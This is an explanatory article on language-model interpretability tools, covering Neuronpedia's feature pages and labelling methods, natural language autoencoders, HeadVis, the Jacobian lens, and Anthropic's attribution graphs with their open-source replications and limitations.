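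Some labels fail because one short phrase can't cover a neuron's several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that breaks a neuron's activations into simple components, groups them into separate meanings, and revises each explanation after checking it against the neuron. Its explanations matched the activations significantly better than those written in one attempt.

A label can also be accurate but too general to be useful. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that the usual labelling methods produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which would fit any neuron in that model. Their Python-specific method gave labels such as "for loop and its iterable". They warned researchers that this release had not been fully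 validated.

### Cheaper labels for millions of features

Scoring every token with GPT-4 is too expensive for large dictionaries. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released open-source software that generates and scores explanations much more cheaply. In one of its techniques, a model predicts only whether a whole passage activates the feature. The group estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, 50 million features would cost about $43,000 with Llama instead of nearly $7 million. The open models' explanations were somewhat worse than Claude's.

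In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced a labelling method that also uses the tokens a feature promotes. It can give short labels beginning with "say" to features that mainly make the model write a particular word. This partly corrects for the 2023 method, which left out outputs, but the promoted tokens still don't show what happens when someone changes the feature.

### The turn to researchers

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. He had also said from the start that neurons might be the wrong unit. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, and Lin worked with him to put about 295,000 of their features online.

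*Announcing Neuronpedia* explains the site's new purpose, which was to produce, store and label feature pages for people who train sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder needs thousands of these pages, which is a lot of engineering for a student or a small group. Neuronpedia used an independent reproduction of Anthropic's page design and OpenAI's labelling method. At the time of the announcement, it had more than 600,000 pages. Lin and Bloom compared the site to the shared databases that biologists use for genes and proteins.

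Neuronpedia grew quickly. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a collection from Google DeepMind with more than 64 million features from ten Gemma 3 models. Some of its pages and labels were not yet ready, and the team expected to need a few more weeks. In November 2026 the site returned to its original subject, neurons, with a post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announcing its neuron pages and 1.3 million explanations from the community.

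### Reading a feature page

On Neuronpedia, feature 1430 in a layer-53 dictionary for Gemma 3 27B has the label "URLs starting with `://www`". Its page shows that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the label and that the label has no scores, so a reader has to check it against the other evidence.

The top examples come first. For this feature, they are drawn from 238,145 passages of 512 tokens each (about 122 million tokens in total) in two collections of chatbot conversations. Searching novels or scientific papers might reveal other uses of the feature.

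The promoted tokens can help when a label is cryptic. Another feature of the same model, number 167685 in a layer-56 dictionary, is labelled "J" on Neuronpedia. The feature might respond to the letter, make the model write it, or both. A reader can compare the top examples with the promoted tokens to find out.

A feature with an activation density of one token in 10,000 activates about 12,000 times in that collection, far more often than a page can show. If a label describes something rare but the feature's density is high, the label probably covers only part of what the feature does.

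In early 2024, Lin used the live test on a GPT-2 Small feature whose 20 top examples all contained "love". GPT-4 had labelled it accordingly. The feature did not activate when he replaced "love" with "like", but it did when he used "hate". He could not have learned this from the stored examples.

Steering tests the feature's effect on the model. While the model writes, the site replaces its activations $\mathbf{h}$ with

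$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction and the visitor chooses the strength $\alpha$. Visitors can also fix the random seed, so that chance doesn't explain a difference between two answers. If strengthening a supposed "cat" feature makes the model talk about cats, that is better evidence of its effect than any list of examples. A very large $\alpha$, however, can push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, and the result may reveal little about the feature's normal role.

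### How a paper can use the site

An author can link to a feature, embed its page, or share a list of several features. Bloom used lists in a LessWrong post so readers could go through his examples without looking up each feature by number. Lists suit claims about groups of features, such as "these twelve features respond to errors in code", because one link leads to all the evidence. Readers can comment on lists as well as on individual features.

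Since March 2024, Neuronpedia has also had an API that lets programs request the same data. Other people have built tools on the site's data, including Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare, which shows two features side by side.

Neuronpedia limits the rate of requests and asks researchers running large studies to download its exports instead of requesting features one at a time. A page's labels can change after a paper cites it, but an author who saves the exported data for the cited features and records the date can show readers what the page contained at the time.

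### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, Anthropic released three interpretability methods or tools with companion pages on Neuronpedia. (The site also hosts an explorer for attribution graphs.)

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Like OpenAI's method from 2023, this tests an explanation by predicting activations from it, but here the result also trains the explainer. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

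$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the real activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

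In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings, though the change succeeded only about half the time.

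The paper's case studies mostly concern closed Claude models, but Neuronpedia lets readers try the method on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They can chat with either model, select a token to read the explanation of its activation, then edit the model's reply and see what changes. Researchers can also run experiments through the API, which allows 120 requests an hour by default (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). A volunteer later trained an autoencoder for a much smaller Qwen model. The autoencoder handled simple concepts, but Neuronpedia could not reproduce the poetry planning with it.

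The main error to watch for is confabulation, in which an explanation includes invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the input text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's hidden beliefs is true. The same patterns may not hold for claims about those beliefs.

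Neuronpedia also tried the autoencoders on a task they were not trained for, labelling sparse autoencoder features. Some of the labels were reasonable, though Lin and Chanin admit that they don't know why. They then used the autoencoders to score existing labels in three ways:

- They converted the label into an activation and compared it with the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad.
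- They compared the label with the text the autoencoder wrote for the feature. This worked fairly well.
- They used only the last paragraph of that text. This worked slightly better, but only because these autoencoders happen to describe the token itself in their last paragraph.

These scores are cheap, but they measure whether two descriptions agree, and both could be wrong.

### HeadVis

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives every available token a weight between 0 and 1 and copies information mainly from those with high weights. A page about a head therefore has to show pairs of tokens, whereas a page about a neuron can show one activation per token.

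The paper studies four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic released the display's code, but its *headvis* page describes the code as an unmaintained reference version. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) extended the idea to more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Visitors can rank a model's heads by how strongly they show a known behaviour. Lin and Chanin used this ranking on a Qwen model with 192 heads to find an induction head, which helps a model repeat earlier text. The head's page shows it attending to earlier copies of the beetle name "Glenea anticepunctata" to find the next token. Each head's page has its own address, made up of the model, layer and head number, and authors can embed the page.

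Luger and colleagues warn that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Earlier research had described one head as measuring the width of a line of text. HeadVis showed that it also connects the parts of long words and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". The examples did not reveal that, among years, the head responds strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this by trying every year in a fixed sentence.

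The tokens on a page also don't always show what information a head is using. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia, because an earlier head had put information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They had found the earlier head with a function that ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. Anthropic left this function out of the open release, along with the option to type in new sentences.

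HeadVis includes scatter plots that can separate a head's behaviours into clusters. Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, because the plots show only a few dimensions and may miss important differences.

### Jacobian Lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a method for listing the words that a model is ready to say, even if it never says them. They calculate how a small change to the activations in layer $\ell$ affects the model's last layer, at the same token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

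$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix estimates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's output step then converts the estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to output a word from the activation's effect in a particular sentence.

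Neuronpedia demonstrates the lens by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any steps, and "spiders" appears at the top of the lens's list. Visitors can also swap one word for another inside the model, for example to see whether replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to six. Such swaps were easy to overdo in small models, so Neuronpedia had to apply them to fewer layers. In July 2026, the site provided ready-made lenses for 36 models, so researchers did not have to compute their own.

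Researchers can download the lenses under a licence that allows reuse, and a separate site, the *Jacobian Lens Playground*, already runs on them. This part of the evidence would still be available if Neuronpedia's display failed.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens "an imperfect tool". The basic version lists only single tokens, so it misses concepts that take several. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. The comparison with a "global workspace", a theory of how the human brain shares information, is more contentious. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant in models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the fact.

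### Money, staff and outages

If Neuronpedia failed, the many papers that now link to it would all be damaged at once. This nearly became a problem early on. Lin's funding request on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, says that all previous funding had run out by 9 February 2024 and that he was paying the costs himself. He asked for $250,000 a year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. He did all the programming, design and maintenance, and worked more than 70 hours a week. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, then supported the site for a year.

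Lin's request also listed ways the project could fail. He might get too little blunt feedback or be too slow to build useful features. Researchers might find the site confusing or buggy and give up on it. He might lack the money to keep it running reliably and add larger models.

The worry about reliability proved justified in early 2024, when a burst of simultaneous searches triggered a software bug and crashed the server that ran the model. Lin was asleep, and the live functions stayed down for a while. He fixed the bug, but the site has only one engineer, so nobody is available to restart it at night.

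Neuronpedia now has several contributors and belongs to the same organisation as SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders. It lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Having several funders is safer than relying on one, but Anthropic also developed the three methods that the site promoted most heavily in 2026, which could make it awkward to host criticism of them. So far the site has published warnings about confabulation and calls for better tests. It also hosts AxBench, a study that found simple methods better than sparse autoencoders at steering.

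### Could someone else rebuild it?

In March 2025, Lin released the site's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, along with more than four terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and over 50 million explanations. By 2026 the total was five terabytes, which would still fit on a single large hard drive, so a university library could keep a copy. Ecosyste.ms counted 98 copies of the code on GitHub in April 2026, though copying the code is much easier than running the site.

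Stored pages would be the easiest part to restore, because the exports include activations, explanations and details of the features. Live tests and steering also need the models and expensive chips. In August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, the software that runs these functions on Neuronpedia (Lin 2026, *Introducing*). He had compared its results with those of other programs on more than 50 models, and found errors in some of those programs. Such checks could catch mistakes like the one in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1. But an error in shared software would affect many papers at once.

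When Lin released the code, he thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would find it too poorly documented or organised to use. He expected his own team to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations for a while. The project has since improved its tools, but a new team would still have to learn a large system built mainly by one person.

A copy of Neuronpedia at a new address would not repair the links in published papers. But if the copy kept the same address structure, readers would only have to replace the site's name in each link.

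## Attribution graphs: articles whose main figure is an explorable diagram

A feature page describes one component of a model, while an attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and by how much, as a model produced one token. In March 2025, Anthropic published two long articles about these graphs on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

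The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is "Austin" either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model to distinguish between the two.

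### Replacing neurons with transcoder features

A transformer's MLP layers contain its neurons and process each token separately, while its attention layers move information between tokens. Most of the neurons are polysemantic, so a graph of them would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced the neurons with the features of a transcoder.

A transcoder is a network that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, with only a few of its many features active at a time. WeightLens also relies on transcoders.

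Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. It approximates the output of MLP layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{k}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{k}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ contains the directions they write to layer $\ell$.

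Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs, because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders (one per layer) had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could be misleading. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If the model does this, the shorter graph doesn't show it.

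### How closely the replacement fits

To measure the fit, the researchers replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of tests. The tests left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the match on ordinary text might be better. The 50 per cent figure is for the research model, and the Haiku transcoder, which had 30 million features, had a larger reconstruction error (21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model's transcoder).

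For each prompt they studied, the researchers corrected these errors by adding back the difference between each layer's true output and the transcoder's version. They also fixed the attention patterns at the values the original model had used on that prompt. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The outputs match by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

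### Calculating the edges

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, $w_{s \to t}$ is a constant for the prompt, and a feature's total input is simply the sum of the edges leading to it. Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, since the graph can't explain where they come from.

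Suppose four nodes feed a feature that makes the model say "Austin". (These numbers are invented.)

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 50% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 4 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 30% |
| Dallas feature | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Error node | | | 0.6 | 10% |

The Dallas feature looks unimportant here. But if it also supplies 80 per cent of the Texas feature's input, it has an indirect influence of 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent, and its total influence is 50 per cent. To do this calculation for the whole graph, the researchers put the shares into a matrix $P$, ignoring whether each edge is positive or negative, and add up paths of every length:

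$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots$$

### What pruning removes

Haiku's transcoder had an average of 235 active features per token, so the graph for a nine-word prompt like the Dallas one would have more than 2,000 nodes and could have millions of edges. Anthropic's program ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the top ones that account for about 80 per cent of that influence. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

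The researchers set the 80 per cent threshold by hand. They published four versions of the graph for one acronym prompt to show how much it matters:

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but raises the share of unexplained input from 13 to 30 per cent.

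### From the pruned graph to the Dallas figure

Clicking on a node in the interactive graph shows the nodes that influenced it most and those it influenced most. For a feature, it also shows text examples and the tokens the feature promotes, as on Anthropic's feature pages. The researchers used these to label the features by hand. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable.

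They then grouped features that played the same role into supernodes. In the Dallas figure, the "Dallas" supernode leads to "Texas", which leads to "say Austin". A second path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". This suggests that Haiku does take the intermediate step through Texas, although Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut also operates.

Grouping features involves judging which of their properties matter for the prompt. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, so the researchers merged the three. They tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods handled all the cases they needed.

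A group's name does not always fit every feature in it. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, the group named after him and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". A reader can discover this only by opening the feature's examples.

Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified figures explain. The figures deliberately omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Each figure in the companion article therefore comes with a more detailed interactive graph. As Victor recommended, the text also makes sense to readers who don't use the graphs.

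### Testing the Texas step

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku completed the sentence with other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

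They also made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The effect on the "Texas" features is weaker evidence than it looks, because when one feature feeds another directly and attention is fixed, suppressing the first is almost mathematically certain to weaken the second. Effects further along the chain are better evidence because they could have contradicted the graph, and the model's final answer is the best test. The answer "Sacramento" is particularly convincing because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced it.

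The interventions were also much stronger than anything in normal operation. The researchers usually had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that each intervention captures only part of a mechanism.

In Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into two paths, but not precise predictions of what happens when one of them fails.

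Ameisen and colleagues also removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its actual effect on later features was 0.72. However, the responses of the local replacement model and the original differed more at layers farther from the one the researchers had changed. A chain of two or three steps is therefore more trustworthy than one that runs through the whole model.

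Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes. In one unsuccessful case, they couldn't trace what made the model refuse a malware request written in scrambled spelling, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

### circuit-tracer and its graph explorer

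Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced that people outside Anthropic could make their own attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme, had written a software library called circuit-tracer. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a graph explorer for it there.

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes an explorer that generates a graph within seconds of a visitor typing a prompt. It first supported Google's Gemma 2 2B. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other methods or models, and a validator checks the file for missing fields. Visitors had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June. In August, the explorer gained steering, support for the Qwen3 4B model, and scrolling for long prompts (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship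 Opportunity*).

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the interface's four panes. The first shows the whole graph, with a control for pruning it further. The second lists the selected node's strongest connections, and the third shows that node's examples and the tokens it promotes. The fourth lets the user collect important nodes and sort them into labelled groups.

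The web address stores the user's selection, groups and labels, so an author can link a sentence to a particular interpretation of a graph. A sceptical reader can open the link, break up a group and try a different grouping, which a link to a feature page doesn't allow. The underlying graph and the examples still have to come from a server.

The library also runs on a researcher's own computer. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single GPU, whereas earlier open-source tools were limited to 2 billion. To save memory, it loads part of the transcoders from disk only when needed.

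### What outsiders could reproduce

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire published a joint report on Neuronpedia, with an opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. By then, several groups had rebuilt the method, and users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. EleutherAI released a second library, and Goodfire tested its own version on an already understood mechanism in GPT-2 that compares two numbers.

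The replications confirmed many of the original findings and mostly produced sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. Anthropic's examples for Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model included multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations. But the joint report describes the behaviours in these small models as often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

Readers can explore the published Haiku graphs on Anthropic's site or Neuronpedia and regroup the nodes. They can't graph a new prompt, suppress a feature or repeat the Sacramento test on Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They can do all of these things on Gemma, but if Gemma behaves differently, they won't know whether the original claim was wrong or the models differ.

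Computing time and storage are another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. According to the joint report, storing the activations for a billion training tokens from a small Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes.

The first public graphs therefore used ordinary per-layer transcoders, which already existed but tend to leave more of the model's computation unexplained than cross-layer transcoders do. The usual measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. On one prompt, Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and its per-layer ones 0.37. The gap was smaller in the joint report's tests on GPT-2.

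A replacement model that imitates the original better doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph. The GPT-2 researchers retrained one set of transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The joint report describes two further limits. Each graph explains only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds any two numbers. Transcoders can also break a continuous structure into separate features. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs show addition as a table of separate features for different combinations of digits. Feature dictionaries similarly split InceptionV1's circle of curve orientations into pieces.

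### Adding attention

The graphs show which information attention moved, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a story that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this only to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because the previous word was "Aunt".

Attribution graphs are less informative for multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified B as correct.

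Attention is harder to divide up because it depends on two tokens at once. Roughly, the score that determines how much token $t$ attends to an earlier token $s$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i[t]\; a_j[s]\; m_{ij}$$

where $a_i[t]$ and $a_j[s]$ are the activations of features on the two tokens, and $m_{ij}$ is positive if that pair of features increases attention. With 235 active features on each token, one attention head has about 55,000 pairs to consider for every pair of tokens.

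OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, extended the graphs to cover this. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already described how to replace a model's attention layers with thousands of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at once. Each head writes in a single direction, so it can appear in a graph as one node. The team combined these heads with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model.

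Since April 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia have been able to make such graphs for Qwen3 1.7B, and Lin and colleagues illustrated the launch with a new version of the Dallas graph. Triangles stand for attention heads and circles for transcoder features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a triangle shows the features and feature pairs that contributed most to where the head attends. For the Aunt Sally story, a good explanation would pair a feature for the current word "Aunt" with one that marks "Sally" as the word after "Aunt".

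This fills the largest gap in the 2025 graphs, but it adds a second kind of node for the reader to interpret and a second replacement that may not match the original. Other researchers avoid replacing attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes the model's own attention sparser. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces signals through the original attention heads in a single run of the model.

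### How hard the graphs are to read

Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface is "fairly complex" and takes time to learn. Few readers will study every node to check one figure, because at an assumed two minutes per node, the 55-node acronym graph would take nearly two hours and a 300-node graph would take ten.

Two careful readers could also reach different conclusions. Ameisen and colleagues called the grouping inherently subjective and left readers to judge whether their groups made sense. Even arithmetic features were hard to label from text examples alone. The researchers thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 covered any sum ending in 5. They noticed such mistakes by plotting the features on every pair of numbers below 100, which is impossible for a subject like refusals.

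A user study could give several people the same unlabelled graph and compare how they group its nodes, how they explain it and how long they take. In August 2025, the joint report still listed a related measurement as future work, namely how long researchers take to explain an unfamiliar behaviour correctly with different tools.

Better labels help because the label is often all a reader sees when hovering over a node. Lin gives two examples from Gemma in which Neuronpedia's June 2025 labelling method improved a label. The method chose "cities" for a feature whose old description mixed locations, political words and code. It chose "say 8" instead of "citation numbers" for a feature whose top examples all had 8 as the next token.

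Others have tried to automate the whole process of interpreting a graph. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, use additional prompts to work out what the features do. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that forms the groups automatically. One language model then describes each group, and another scores the description by simulation, as in OpenAI's method for labelling neurons. Automatic grouping is repeatable, so two people who run the same program can start from the same figure.

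A volunteer project, circuit-motifs, ignores the labels and counts recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. It works on any graph in Neuronpedia's format, so it can compare graphs from different models and laboratories.

Transcoders may also be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a model's own neurons can give sparse circuits. Using neurons would remove the need to train a replacement model and avoid its errors, since a graph that includes every neuron has a replacement score of 1. The difficulty is keeping the graph small. Ameisen and colleagues had found that, after weak activations were removed, neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder.

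*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found neurons and transcoders more closely matched. With 10 to 100 active units, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another common type of transcoder did not. The paper also uses neurons to examine distress in Gemma 3 27B, a model too large for most public transcoder graphs. To keep the figure readable, the researchers had Claude Haiku select the neurons that seemed related to apology or distress, so readers can't judge from the figure whether unrelated neurons mattered just as much.
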